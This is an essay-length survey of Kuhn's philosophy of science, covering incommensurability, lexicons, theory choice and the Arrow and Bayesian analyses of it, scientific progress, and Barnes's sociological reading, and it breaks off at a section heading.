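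Physicists usually describe Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's that is accurate at low speeds. A body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum mv in Newton's mechanics and mv/√(1 − v²/c²) in Einstein's, where c is the speed of light. Einstein's value is larger by five parts in a billion at the earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, and by a quarter at six-tenths of the speed of light.

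Physicists can derive an equation that looks like Newton's from Einstein's theory by assuming low speeds. Kuhn did not dispute the arithmetic, but he objected that the m in the derived equation is still Einstein's mass, so the equation means something different from Newton's. He thought that "mass", "force", "space" and "time" get their meanings partly from one another, so physicists could not change the meaning of one and leave the others alone. If he was right, it is a mistake to say that Einstein described the same quantity as Newton, only more accurately. But one can still say that Einstein predicted Mercury's motion better, because astronomers can check a planet's position without deciding what "mass" means.

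### Working in different worlds

Kuhn drew these claims together by saying that supporters of competing paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds". In his examples, one world contains stones that fall with difficulty where another contains pendulums, and space is flat in one and curved in another. He admitted he could not explain exactly what he meant, and he said that the world itself does not change with the paradigm. Some readers nevertheless concluded that scientists create the world by adopting a theory. The sociologist David Bloor later gave world change a social interpretation.

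Paul Hoyningen-Huene, a German philosopher who worked with Kuhn, reconciled the two statements with a distinction from Immanuel Kant. The world-in-itself exists whatever anyone thinks, but nobody can know it directly. The phenomenal world is the world as people experience it, which the mind helps to shape. Kant believed the mind's contribution is fixed. On Hoyningen-Huene's reading, Kuhn believed part of it comes from the paradigm, so a revolution changes the phenomenal world while the world-in-itself stays the same.

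This removes the contradiction, but a world that nobody can describe does not help explain why some experiments fail. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, came close to accepting the Kantian reading and partly answered this difficulty. He called his position "a sort of post-Darwinian Kantianism" and granted that whatever lies behind experience is indescribable. But he held that the world people experience is solid, that they find it already in place, and that it can supply decisive evidence against a hypothesis. He compared this world to an ecological niche, which one cannot identify apart from the species living in it but which still limits how that species can live.

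The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a simpler reading, in which individual things stay the same but scientists sort them into new kinds. Shan reports that Bird prefers a psychological account of how a revolution changes scientists' thinking, and believes it can also explain how the phenomenal world changes. Both proposals make Kuhn's claim less startling and easier to believe, and Hacking's is closer to the theory Kuhn was developing by then.

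### Lexicons that cannot be merged

Kuhn spent his last years on a book about incommensurability, *The Plurality of Worlds*, unfinished when he died in 1996. Bojana Mladenović published the manuscript in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). According to her *Editor's Introduction* (2022), Kuhn planned nine chapters and left complete drafts of five, part of a sixth and sparse notes for the rest. The evidence for his views on truth and reality in this period therefore comes mostly from lectures and articles.

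The theory begins with kind terms, words for sorts of things, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet". A community's lexicon is the structured set of kind terms that its members share. They learn these terms from examples, several at a time, as Johnny learned to tell swans from geese, and learn what to expect of each kind. In the manuscript, Kuhn drew on research in developmental psychology to argue that infants have an inborn ability to track objects and sort them into kinds, and that learning a language refines and restructures this ability.

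Kuhn added the no-overlap principle, under which two kinds cannot share members unless one includes the other. Dogs and mammals can share members because all dogs are mammals, but dogs and cats cannot. People expect different things of different kinds, so they would have conflicting expectations of an animal that was both a dog and a cat. When European naturalists first examined a platypus, which has fur and a beak, lays eggs and feeds its young on milk, they had to redraw part of their classification of animals rather than just add a word to it.

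The principle is too strong as a rule about all classification. Some dogs are pets and some pets are not dogs, and this causes no trouble because nobody uses the two words as rival answers to the same question. The principle is more plausible for kinds that compete within a single classification and support different predictions.

Astronomers' use of "planet" shows how two classifications can partly overlap. Ptolemy's followers counted seven planets, by which they meant stars that wander among the fixed stars, while Copernicus's followers used the word for bodies that go round the sun and counted six.

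| Body | Ptolemaic classification | Copernican classification |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Planet | Central body |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite of the earth |
| Earth | Central body | Planet |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | Planets | Planets |

The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds called "planet" share five members, but neither kind includes the other. Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer tries to add the Copernican kind to the old lexicon under a new name. Mars then belongs to both kinds, so it should go round the earth as a planet in the old sense and round the sun as a planet in the new sense. The astronomer cannot use both kinds to predict what Mars will do, and so has to choose one lexicon.

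The obvious objection is that the astronomer could deny the sentence "Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go round the sun". Kuhn's reply can be reconstructed from an example he borrowed from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis* and *paillasson*, but none covers exactly what "mat" does. A French speaker can find a true sentence about any particular cat on any particular mat, but no single French sentence is true in all and only the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. Similarly, the list of six bodies covers the known cases but doesn't tell astronomers what to expect of new ones. When they recognised Uranus as a planet in 1781, they at once expected it to behave like the other six. The failure of translation is real but small, because the two sides can still use the list to state their main disagreement about the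 solar system.

Kuhn used lexicons to restate his claim about different worlds. A lexicon lets people describe many possible worlds, and scientists doing normal science try to find out which of them is actual. Astronomers using Ptolemy's lexicon could describe many arrangements of planets around the earth and use observations to choose among them, but they could not describe the earth as one of the planets without changing what "planet" meant. A revolution changes the lexicon so that scientists can describe possible worlds they could not describe before.

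Kuhn's final theory fits "planet" better than it fits "mass", the most famous example of incommensurability. Unlike a swan, mass does not belong to a set of contrasting kinds. Students learn the word together with "force", through laws such as f = ma. Kuhn called such terms singletons. Mladenović reports that Kuhn thought singletons were the main source of incommensurability in mature science, but that his notes suggest he doubted whether the no-overlap principle applies to all of them, so the place of "mass" in the theory remains unsettled.

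### Specialties as well as periods

In 1962 Kuhn mainly compared earlier science with later science. By 1990 he thought that incommensurability also separates specialties that exist at the same time. The physicist and the chemist who disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule, for example, had different lexicons. A revolution usually leaves more specialties than before. Some split off from a parent field, while others, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology, form where two fields seem to overlap. A field of the second type soon acquires its own journals, societies and lexicon, although people often welcome it as a reunion of the two older fields.

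Kuhn compared the splitting of science into specialties to the formation of species. Just as a population becomes a species when its members stop breeding with outsiders, a group of scientists becomes a specialty when differences between lexicons limit what its members can discuss with outsiders. He suspected, with some regret, that science needs this isolation, because specialised lexicons let scientists solve more puzzles than one shared lexicon would. He offered this as a sketch, and a simpler explanation is that specialists may have trouble talking to outsiders just because each field takes years to learn.

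Kuhn also came to think that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can always understand each other, since they have had the same training and their lexicons differ in only a few places. These differences accumulate, and only a historian looking back over centuries finds a past theory almost unintelligible. This is more believable than the picture in *Structure*, but it means that incommensurability explains less. If the opponents understand one another, their failure to agree must be due mainly to something else, such as their standards.

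### Learning a language without translating it

In 1974 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of an untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. His argument is roughly that two groups with different conceptual schemes must have languages that neither can translate into the other. But we can recognise someone's sounds as a language only by working out what many of them mean, which requires assuming that the speaker is right about most ordinary things. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to believe that the speaker was talking at all, and once we can translate most of it, we can always treat the remaining differences as differences of belief rather than of concepts. Davidson added that Kuhn described past theories very well in modern English.

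Kuhn replied that Davidson had confused translating a language with learning it. A translator replaces each sentence with one from another existing language. Children learn their first language without translating it, and adults can learn a second in much the same way. Modern English has no word for what Aristotle meant by "motion", so a historian uses examples to teach readers a new use of the word until they can follow Aristotle's reasoning. In Kuhn's phrase, this produces "bilinguals, not translators". Bilinguals must keep track of which language they are using, since the same sentence may be true in one and false in the other.

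Kuhn's reply defeats the argument that anything we cannot translate must be meaningless to us, but it does less against the argument about partial failure of translation. Kuhn needs a way to tell whether Copernicus changed the meaning of "planet" or discovered that the earth is one. His best answer is the no-overlap principle. By this test, astronomers change only a belief if they can add the new claim without redrawing their kinds, and otherwise they change a concept. Davidson could still ask why redrawing the kinds is not just a large change of belief, and I do not think Kuhn's published work settles this.

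### Whether words keep their reference

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, objected in 1967 that a word can change its meaning and still refer to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus. A statement's truth depends on what its words refer to, so two theories whose terms differ in meaning can still contradict each other, and one can be nearer the truth.

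Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam strengthened the objection in the 1970s with the causal theory of reference. On this theory, people fix the reference of a word like "water" by pointing to samples, and the word then refers to whatever has the same underlying nature. People can therefore refer to a substance even when they are badly wrong about it. "Water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because the samples were H₂O.

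McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, points out that Kuhn called this analysis "a great advance" and did not see it as fatal to incommensurability. Kuhn did deny that "water" had always referred to H₂O. He argued that in 1750 the word named a liquid, whereas H₂O also includes ice and steam, which chemists then classed separately. Kuukkanen, in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, thinks this reply succeeds. An essential property may be necessary for belonging to a kind, but it is not sufficient, because similarities and differences that scientists may later revise also matter.

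Still, the liquid that people called water in 1750 was mostly H₂O, so the two uses overlap a good deal. Howard Sankey, whom McDowell criticises, argues that such overlap is enough for comparing theories. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's followers were both talking about Mars when they disagreed about what it orbits. This is a sound reply to the claim that the theories cannot be compared, but Kuhn did not hold that view. McDowell adds that to understand an old term, a historian needs to know which problems people used it to solve, which a list of the things it referred to does not show.

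Mass is a harder case. In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same at every speed, and total mass never changes. No quantity in Einstein's physics has both properties. A body's rest mass is the same at every speed, but the rest masses of the parts need not add up to that of the whole. A helium nucleus, for example, has less rest mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. Total energy divided by c² stays constant in an isolated system, but a body's share of it grows with speed. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each quantity. On this view, Newton's mechanics is still approximately true at low speeds whichever quantity one chooses, so Einstein's can count as an improvement, even though "mass" did not simply keep one reference from one theory to the next.

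The causal theory has trouble with "phlogiston" too, since nobody ever had a sample to point to. Philip Kitcher suggested in 1978 that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to samples of oxygen, although "phlogiston" referred to nothing. It seems one has to examine each word separately, and sometimes each use of it.

### Whether the cases support the thesis

In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* (2015), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi asked what reason there is to accept the later form of the thesis. He argued first that incommensurability does not follow from a change in what a term refers to. "Kid" refers to a young goat in zoology and to a child in everyday speech, but the two vocabularies are compatible. He also argued that it does not follow when scientists drop a term. Stahl's followers could have kept phlogiston and added oxygen, saying that a metal loses phlogiston and gains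 oxygen when it burns, which would have explained the gain in weight.

The "kid" example does not address Kuhn's later theory, because the two uses of "kid" are unrelated, whereas the two uses of "planet" are rival ways of sorting the same bodies. The phlogiston example is better because it shows that even two famous rival theories may have been easier to combine than Kuhn supposed.

Mizrahi's second argument is that Kuhn generalised from a few selected cases. He offers research on the circulation of the blood as an example of continuity. The Greek physician Galen had taught that blood passes from the right side of the heart to the left through pores in the wall between them. In 1555 Andreas Vesalius reported that he had never found these pores, and four years later Realdo Colombo argued that the blood goes through the lungs instead. William Harvey, who established that blood circulates round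 the whole body, looked for the small connections between arteries and veins that Galen's theory also required, but could not see them. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi found them in frogs' lungs with a microscope. The anatomists kept working on Galen's problems, and the new theory kept his idea that small vessels connect the arteries and veins.

Mizrahi argues, without claiming to refute Kuhn, that the thesis has little value unless it holds for most revolutions. Otherwise, he says, it is only an observation about some episodes, like the observation that some involve fraud. This undervalues the thesis, because a historian who knows that old terms may belong to a different classification will read old texts more carefully, even if most of them turn out to be easy to translate.

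Other philosophers answered that Mizrahi had asked for the wrong kind of support. Patton (2015), in *Incommensurability and the Bonfire of the Meta-Theories*, traces incommensurability to changes in the rules that a paradigm sets for solving problems, and holds that anyone who denies the priority of paradigms has no good argument for the thesis. James Marcum, in *What's the Support for Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis?*, holds that argument is not the only support for the thesis and may not be the most persuasive. He appeals instead to the historian's experience of reading old texts. Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, denies that Kuhn was proposing an empirical hypothesis.

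Kuhn gave Kindi's reading some support in 1990, when he said that he and his colleagues had overrated history as a source of evidence, and that its main value was the perspective it gave them. By then he also defined a revolution as a change that requires scientists to redraw some of their kinds. On that definition every revolution involves some incommensurability, and no historical case could show otherwise. But the definition does not settle how many of the great changes in science were revolutions of this sort, and Mizrahi is right that a handful of chosen examples is not enough to answer that question.

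## How scientists choose between paradigms, and whether the choice is progress

Kuhn wrote in 1962 that proof cannot resolve a dispute between paradigms, and that each side has to persuade the other. He added that someone who resists a new theory for life has broken no rule of science. In his view, historians can find people, such as Priestley, who resisted for unreasonably long, but not a point at which resistance became illogical. Many philosophers took this to mean that scientific revolutions are irrational. Kuhn replied in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a 1973 lecture published in 1977.

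### Five shared values and no algorithm

Kuhn's argument starts from a point his critics accepted, that scientists largely agree about what makes a theory good. He listed five qualities but did not claim that the list was complete. An accurate theory has consequences that agree with existing experiments and observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor the accepted theories of related subjects. A theory has broad scope if it explains much more than the observations it was designed for, and it is simple if it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena or to previously unnoticed relations among known ones.

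Kuhn's next premise is that these values are imprecise. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed only one circle per planet, instead of two, to explain roughly why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. But calculating where Mars would be on a certain night took about as much work with either system. Professional astronomers spent their time on such calculations, so it was more natural for them to judge simplicity by the work required. Kepler and Galileo, however, were impressed by the smaller number of circles.

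The values also conflict. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Copernicus's system predicted no more accurately than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, so Kepler must have had other reasons for preferring it. A single value, such as accuracy, can favour both sides. The oxygen theory better accounted for weights in chemical reactions, and the phlogiston theory better explained why metals are alike, so chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more.

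Kuhn concluded that the shared values do not form an algorithm that would lead every scientist to the same choice. Scientists must also decide how to interpret and weigh each value, and these decisions depend partly on their training, experience and personality. Two reasonable scientists can therefore choose different paradigms on the same evidence.

Kuhn thought that science benefits from this disagreement. Suppose every scientist followed the same algorithm for choosing theories. If it made new theories easy to accept, the whole field would abandon a good theory as soon as an attractive rival appeared, before anyone could improve the old one. If it made them hard to accept, nobody would do the work needed to show that a new theory deserved acceptance. When scientists weigh the values differently, a few take up the new theory early while the rest continue with the old one, and the community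 spreads its risk.

This is a good reason for scientists to work on different theories, but a weaker reason for them to believe different ones. In 1990 Philip Kitcher showed that scientists who agree on each approach's chance of success may still divide their efforts. If each wants credit for the solution, some will choose the less promising approach because fewer people are working on it. So a community could spread its risk even if its members all used the same algorithm for judging theories.

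### The charge of irrationalism

Shapere presented Kuhn as a relativist in his review, and two years later wrote that on Kuhn's view a group's decision to adopt a paradigm could not rest on good reasons of any kind. Lakatos wrote that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter for "mob psychology". Kuhn said the charge continued to surprise him, since he had always agreed that the usual criteria play a vital part in the choice. But his language in *Structure* had encouraged it. He compared the change of paradigm to a religious conversion and said that a scientist who adopts a new paradigm early must do so on faith.

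The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute to an assumption, shared by many philosophers at the time, that being rational means following rules. On that assumption, the choice between paradigms is irrational if Kuhn is right that rules don't decide it. But the assumption is doubtful, because seeing that two brothers look alike isn't irrational, even though nobody does it by applying a rule.

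Kuhn replied by distinguishing judgement from taste. People who say they enjoyed a film are reporting a taste, and nobody can argue them out of it. If they say the film was a potboiler, their friends can ask for reasons, compare it with other films and perhaps persuade them otherwise. Kuhn thought that choosing a theory involves this kind of judgement. Scientists have to give reasons for their choices, and colleagues can show that the reasons are bad, although no rule determines how much a good reason should count.

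Calling the criteria "values" may concede too much to the critics. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, the philosopher John Norton objects that the word suggests a free choice. Two people can hold opposed values without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. Kuhn held that the five values are part of what makes an activity science. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* attributes to him the view that a rational choice is one based on the values that characterise the activity. On this view, people are free to prefer theories that comfort the poor or flatter the nation, but they are then no longer doing science. This answers Norton's worry about which values scientists hold. It is a weaker answer to the worry about how much weight each value gets, which Kuhn left to the individual within wide limits.

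Kuhn relied on the community to make up for differences between individuals, and asked what better criterion there could be than the decision of the scientific group. As Tsou explains, the American philosopher Helen Longino thought that Kuhn paid too much attention to individuals' choices, and she located objectivity in how a community handles criticism. She demanded more of the community than Kuhn did. It must have recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and public standards to guide that criticism. Its members must also change their views in response and treat one another as intellectual equals. These conditions fill a gap in Kuhn's account, because a community gains little from dissenters if it ignores them.

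### Too many algorithms or none

Kuhn's claim that there is no algorithm could mean either that there are many acceptable ones or that there are none at all. He meant the former. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argued that the problem might be the latter, using a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how to combine the preferences of many voters into one ranking of the candidates. Okasha treated each of Kuhn's values as a voter who ranks the competing theories. (He set aside the imprecision of the values, on the ground that one can split an ambiguous value such as simplicity into two precise ones.)

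The most obvious rule is that one theory beats another if it does better on most of the criteria. Suppose scientists rank three theories, A, B and C, as follows.

| Place | Accuracy | Simplicity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope. The rule therefore produces a cycle in which every theory loses to another, so it gives no best theory and no ranking.

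Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority rule. Adapted to theories, his theorem concerns any rule that turns rankings by several criteria into one overall ranking, and it involves four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking however the criteria rank the theories.
- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it is better overall.
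- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always prevails whenever it prefers one theory to another.

If there are at least three theories, no rule satisfies all four.

A points system violates independence. Under such a system, a theory gets two points for each first place, one for each second and none for a third. The three theories in the table tie with three points each. If scientists then find that C is less simple than they had thought, so that it falls below A on simplicity, A has four points, B three and C two. A now ranks above B, although A and B compare with each other exactly as before on every criterion.

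Scientists who care about accurate predictions have to give some weight to simplicity, even if, like a strict empiricist, they would rather decide by accuracy and use the other values only to break ties. Measurements contain errors, and a sufficiently complicated formula can fit the errors as well as the facts. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x values, but it will often predict the eleventh badly.

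Another way to avoid the problem is to compare only two theories at a time, since majority rule causes no trouble when there are only two. Most of Kuhn's examples involve two theories. But scientists often have more options. For example, a correlation between x and y might arise because x causes y, because y causes x or because something else causes both. Even Kuhn's favourite case had a third contender, the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth.

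Okasha preferred a solution that the economist Amartya Sen had developed for social choice, which gives the rule more information than rankings. A ranking shows that A is simpler than B, but not by how much, or whether the gain in simplicity is worth a loss of accuracy. The rule needs a measurement of each criterion and some way to compare one criterion with another. Suppose that A scores 8 for accuracy and 2 for simplicity, while B scores 5 and 4. If one adds the scores, A wins by 10 to 9. But if the unit of simplicity is arbitrary, one could equally multiply all the simplicity scores by ten, and then B wins by 45 to 28. If one instead multiplies each one's two scores together, B wins in both cases, by 20 to 16 in the original units and by 200 to 160 in the new ones. The result stays the same because products depend on proportional gains and losses, which do not change with the units, provided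 that each scale has a natural zero and no negative scores.

Statisticians have rules that use this kind of information. The Akaike criterion scores a statistical model by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. If a straight line with two parameters has a log-probability of −20 and a parabola with three has −19.5, the line scores −22 and the parabola −22.5, so the line wins. The parabola fits slightly better, but not by enough to justify the extra parameter. Okasha pointed out that many other rules also satisfy the conditions, such as one that subtracts twice the number of parameters. Unless there is an independent argument for one of them, avoiding Arrow's result this way brings back Kuhn's problem of having too many algorithms.

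It is also unclear how far the escape extends beyond statistics. Nobody knows how to calculate by what percentage Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga argued that the comparisons Okasha needs are seldom available, and Okasha largely agreed. Scientists might instead use a common set of grades, judging a theory "good" on accuracy and "fair" on simplicity without measuring either. Boyer-Kassem (2026) examines this approach in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*.

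Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, denied that Arrow's theorem applies to theory choice. Voters could have had other preferences, so a voting rule must handle any combination of rankings. New data can likewise change which theory fits best, but they cannot change which theory has fewer parameters. If the order of simplicity is fixed, a rule for choosing theories need not handle a different order. Morreau built a small model with seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. If every ranking were possible, there would be more than two billion combinations, but at most 511 can occur in his model.

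In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha accepted the point about simplicity but denied that it removes the threat, because versions of Arrow's theorem hold for many smaller domains. Morreau had himself proved one that applies when scientists use the same rule for many different sets of theories. John Weymark found that with two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties, some rules satisfy the remaining conditions. But under those rules, a single criterion decides between at least one pair among any three theories. The general mathematical question was still open.

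Morreau's objection is strong against the claim that no acceptable algorithm can exist, because that claim depended on cases that cannot arise. But the objection does not provide an algorithm that all scientists should use. Kuhn's view is therefore more defensible than either simpler alternative, that there is one correct rule or that there is none.

### Kuhn and Bayes

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to reconcile Kuhn with the logical empiricists by using a theorem of probability. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, he proposed that scientists can all use the same algorithm and still disagree, because they put different numbers into it. The algorithm is Bayes's theorem, which gives the probability of a theory T after new evidence E:

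P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / [P(T) × P(E | T) + P(not-T) × P(E | not-T)]

Here P(T) is the prior probability, the theory's probability before the new evidence, and P(E | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. All the probabilities assume the same background knowledge. Salmon gives the example of a factory where a new machine makes 5,000 can openers a day, 1 per cent of them defective, and an old machine makes 1,000, 3 per cent of them defective. The prior probability that a can opener came from the new machine is 5/6. If the can opener is defective, that probability falls to (5/6 × 0.01)/(5/6 × 0.01 + 1/6 × 0.03), or 5/8.

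Scientific theories are harder to treat in this way because "not-T" includes every theory that nobody has thought of yet, and no one can say how probable the evidence would be if one of those were true. Salmon avoided the problem by adopting Kuhn's view that scientists always compare a theory with a rival. Dividing the formula for one theory by the formula for the other removes the unknown term:

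P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E | T₁) / P(E | T₂)]

Suppose one chemist considers an old theory a hundred times as probable as a new one, while a second considers them equally probable. They then learn of three independent results, each ten times as probable on the new theory as on the old. After the first result, the first chemist still favours the old theory by ten to one, while the second favours the new theory by ten to one. After the second result, the first chemist is undecided. After the third, both favour the new theory, the first by ten to one and the second by a thousand to one. As in Kuhn's account, reasonable people disagree for a time but eventually agree as evidence accumulates.

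The same arithmetic clarifies Kuhn's remark about Priestley. Someone who still prefers the old theory after six such results must have started out thinking it more than a million times as probable as the new one. Continuing to resist never becomes contradictory, however many results come in, but the prior opinion it requires becomes less and less reasonable.

Kuhn's values mostly affect a theory's prior probability. A theory that contradicts itself has a prior of zero, and one that contradicts well-established theories has a low prior. Salmon thought that simplicity usually raises the prior, but that specialists have to judge how much simplicity to expect in their own field. A fruitful theory has a higher prior if it unifies many phenomena, and its probability rises more when it successfully predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. Accuracy, in the sense of agreement with the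 data, fits most naturally into the likelihoods, although Salmon discussed it mainly in terms of how informative a theory is and how convenient it is to use.

He thought priors should be estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded, not mere personal opinions, so a scientist's hangover or dislike of a rival should not affect them. Newton's inverse-square law of gravity, for instance, was plausible before anyone tested it, because a force that spreads evenly in all directions is diluted over a sphere whose surface grows as the square of the radius. But past successes do not fix the prior exactly, because every theory resembles many earlier ones in different respects, and scientists can disagree about which resemblances matter.

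The astronomical case shows how the proposal works with three theories. Through his telescope, Galileo saw Venus change from a thin crescent to an almost full disc. Copernicus's and Tycho's systems both entailed these phases, whereas in Ptolemy's system Venus should always have looked much like a crescent. The observation therefore eliminated Ptolemy's system, but it did not favour Copernicus's over Tycho's, because its likelihood was 1 under both.

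Copernicus's system also implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly during the year as the earth moves round the sun, but nobody could detect such a shift. Copernicans replied that the stars are too far away for anyone to see it. With that assumption, the observations were as likely on their theory as on Tycho's, but they now had to defend the assumption as well as the theory. If an astronomer found the two systems equally plausible and gave the assumption one chance in five, Tycho's system would be five times as probable as Copernicus's and the assumption together. Salmon thought that Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton.

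The proposal leaves out scope. Newton's laws have broader scope than Kepler's and Galileo's laws together and, apart from small corrections, entail them. Newton's laws therefore cannot be more probable than the earlier laws, which would be true whenever Newton's were. A scientist who cared only about probability would prefer theories that say as little as possible. Salmon replied that scientists want information as well as truth, but Bayes's theorem doesn't determine how much risk of error the extra information is worth.

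Salmon also assumed that both sides share their background knowledge, and he admitted that he had not dealt with incommensurability. These omissions matter most for revolutions. The two chemists in the example came to agree because they accepted the same results and likelihoods, but followers of rival paradigms may dispute either. So Salmon gave a convincing account of how people can reason alike and still disagree for a while, but he did not remove the need for the judgements that Kuhn thought no algorithm could replace. He himself called the algorithms trivial and said that the important part is the judgement behind the numbers.

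### Progress without a goal

Scientists of good judgement can disagree about a new paradigm, but Kuhn never doubted that science progresses. A community usually adopts a new paradigm only if it solves an important problem that the old one could not and preserves most of the old one's ability to solve problems, although some explanations may be lost. Over several revolutions, scientists therefore solve more puzzles, and more precisely. In his 1970 postscript, Kuhn said that someone who did not know the dates of two theories from the same field could usually tell which came later from the accuracy of their predictions and the number of problems they solved.

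Kuhn denied that this progress leads towards a final truth, and compared it to biological evolution. He thought the idea that evolution has no goal had disturbed Darwin's contemporaries most. Species became more varied and specialised because some organisms did better than their competitors, not because they were developing towards an ideal plant or animal. Similarly, scientists choose the best of the theories they have, and over time this produces more specialties, with more powerful instruments and more exact theories. One can measure this progress from the beginnings of science without knowing where it will end.

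Kuhn's analogy between scientific change and evolution has limits. Scientists invent theories in order to solve problems, but mutations do not occur in order to solve an organism's problems. Scientists also often say that they are trying to find out the truth, whereas species have no aims. But the analogy is good enough for Kuhn's main purpose, which was to establish that steady improvement does not require a final goal.

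Scientific realists object that scientists do more than solve puzzles. They hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, and that later theories are generally closer to the truth. Otherwise, as Putnam argued in 1975, the success of science would be a miracle. In 1818, for example, Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to the French Academy. Siméon-Denis Poisson, who did not believe the theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. This seemed absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Realists think the best explanation is that light really behaves like a wave.

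Kuhn might answer that success needs no such explanation. In 1980 the Dutch-American philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an evolutionary version of this answer, arguing that current theories are successful because scientists dropped the unsuccessful ones. This explains why the theories in today's textbooks fit the evidence scientists used to select them, but not why a particular theory should then correctly predict something nobody had looked for, as Fresnel's did.

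Kuhn has a stronger reply from the history of science. Fresnel thought that light waves travelled through an ether, which physicists no longer believe in. A theory can therefore make astonishing predictions while being badly wrong about what exists. Kuhn also saw no steady direction in how successive theories describe the world. He wrote that, in some important respects, Einstein's general theory of relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. He may have been thinking of how they explain a falling stone. In Newton's theory a force pulls it, while in Einstein's it falls because of the structure of the space around it, and in Aristotle's because of its own natural motion. A realist can respond that the mathematics of how waves add and cancel, which produced Fresnel's prediction, survived. This is a fair response, but it means that realists must say which parts of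 today's theories to believe before later scientists discover which ones to discard.

More radically, Kuhn claimed that it makes no sense to speak of theories coming closer to the truth. He argued that judging this would require comparing a theory with the world from a position outside all theories, which he called an Archimedean platform, and that nobody can occupy one. Realists answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that knowledge does not require such a position. If a method reliably leads to true beliefs, people who use it can gain knowledge, even if they cannot prove its reliability without relying on other parts of science. Similarly, people trust their eyesight even though they use their eyes to test it.

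Sankey applies a similar argument to the five values in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*. Kuhn said that these are the values of science, but he did not explain why anyone who wants knowledge should follow them. Sankey answers that good methodological norms are reliable means of reaching the truth. This gives scientists a reason to care about the norms, but he accepts that scientists still have to judge which norms are relevant and how much each should count. His answer also requires realists to show that simplicity, for example, is a sign of truth and not just a convenience.

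Kuhn's account of progress as puzzle-solving is easier to defend than his rejection of nearness to the truth. Realists can accept that later theories solve more puzzles, since they take this as evidence that those theories are closer to the truth. But Kuhn's argument that we have no outside standpoint from which to judge such closeness threatens more than realism. If it prevents us from saying that Copernicus was closer to the truth than Ptolemy, it also makes it hard to say that a chemist has correctly identified a rare earth. In his later work, Kuhn tried to solve this problem by allowing statements to be true or false within a lexicon, while denying that a lexicon as a whole can be true. That protects the results of normal science, but it leaves open whether the lexicon in which the earth is a planet is better in any way besides the puzzles astronomers can solve with it.

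## How shared examples make scientific standards a social matter

Kuhn argued that no algorithm tells scientists which paradigm to choose, and that the choice depends on the judgement of their community. In *T. S. Kuhn and Social Science* (1982), the Edinburgh sociologist Barry Barnes argued that ordinary research depends on the community's judgement just as much. If Barnes was right, sociologists of knowledge have routine laboratory work to explain as well as revolutions.

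Barnes began with scientific training, where he held that students accept what they find in textbooks mainly on the authority of their teachers, as Edwards (1983) explains in *Barry Barnes, The Sociology of Relevance, and the Relevance of Sociology*. He did not think this unreasonable, because people learn most things from others. In Kuhn's example of a boy at the zoo, Johnny used his own eyes but also relied on his father to tell him which birds were swans. Science students similarly learn exemplars, such as Mendel's experiments with peas and Bohr's account of the hydrogen atom, and learn to treat new problems as like them.

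A new problem always resembles the old ones in some respects and differs in others, and Barnes thought that no rule determines which respects count. Scientists could therefore extend an exemplar in several defensible ways. In practice they mostly extend it the same way and correct colleagues who do not. Barnes concluded that what counts as a correct extension depends on what the community accepts.

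### A new case for an old word

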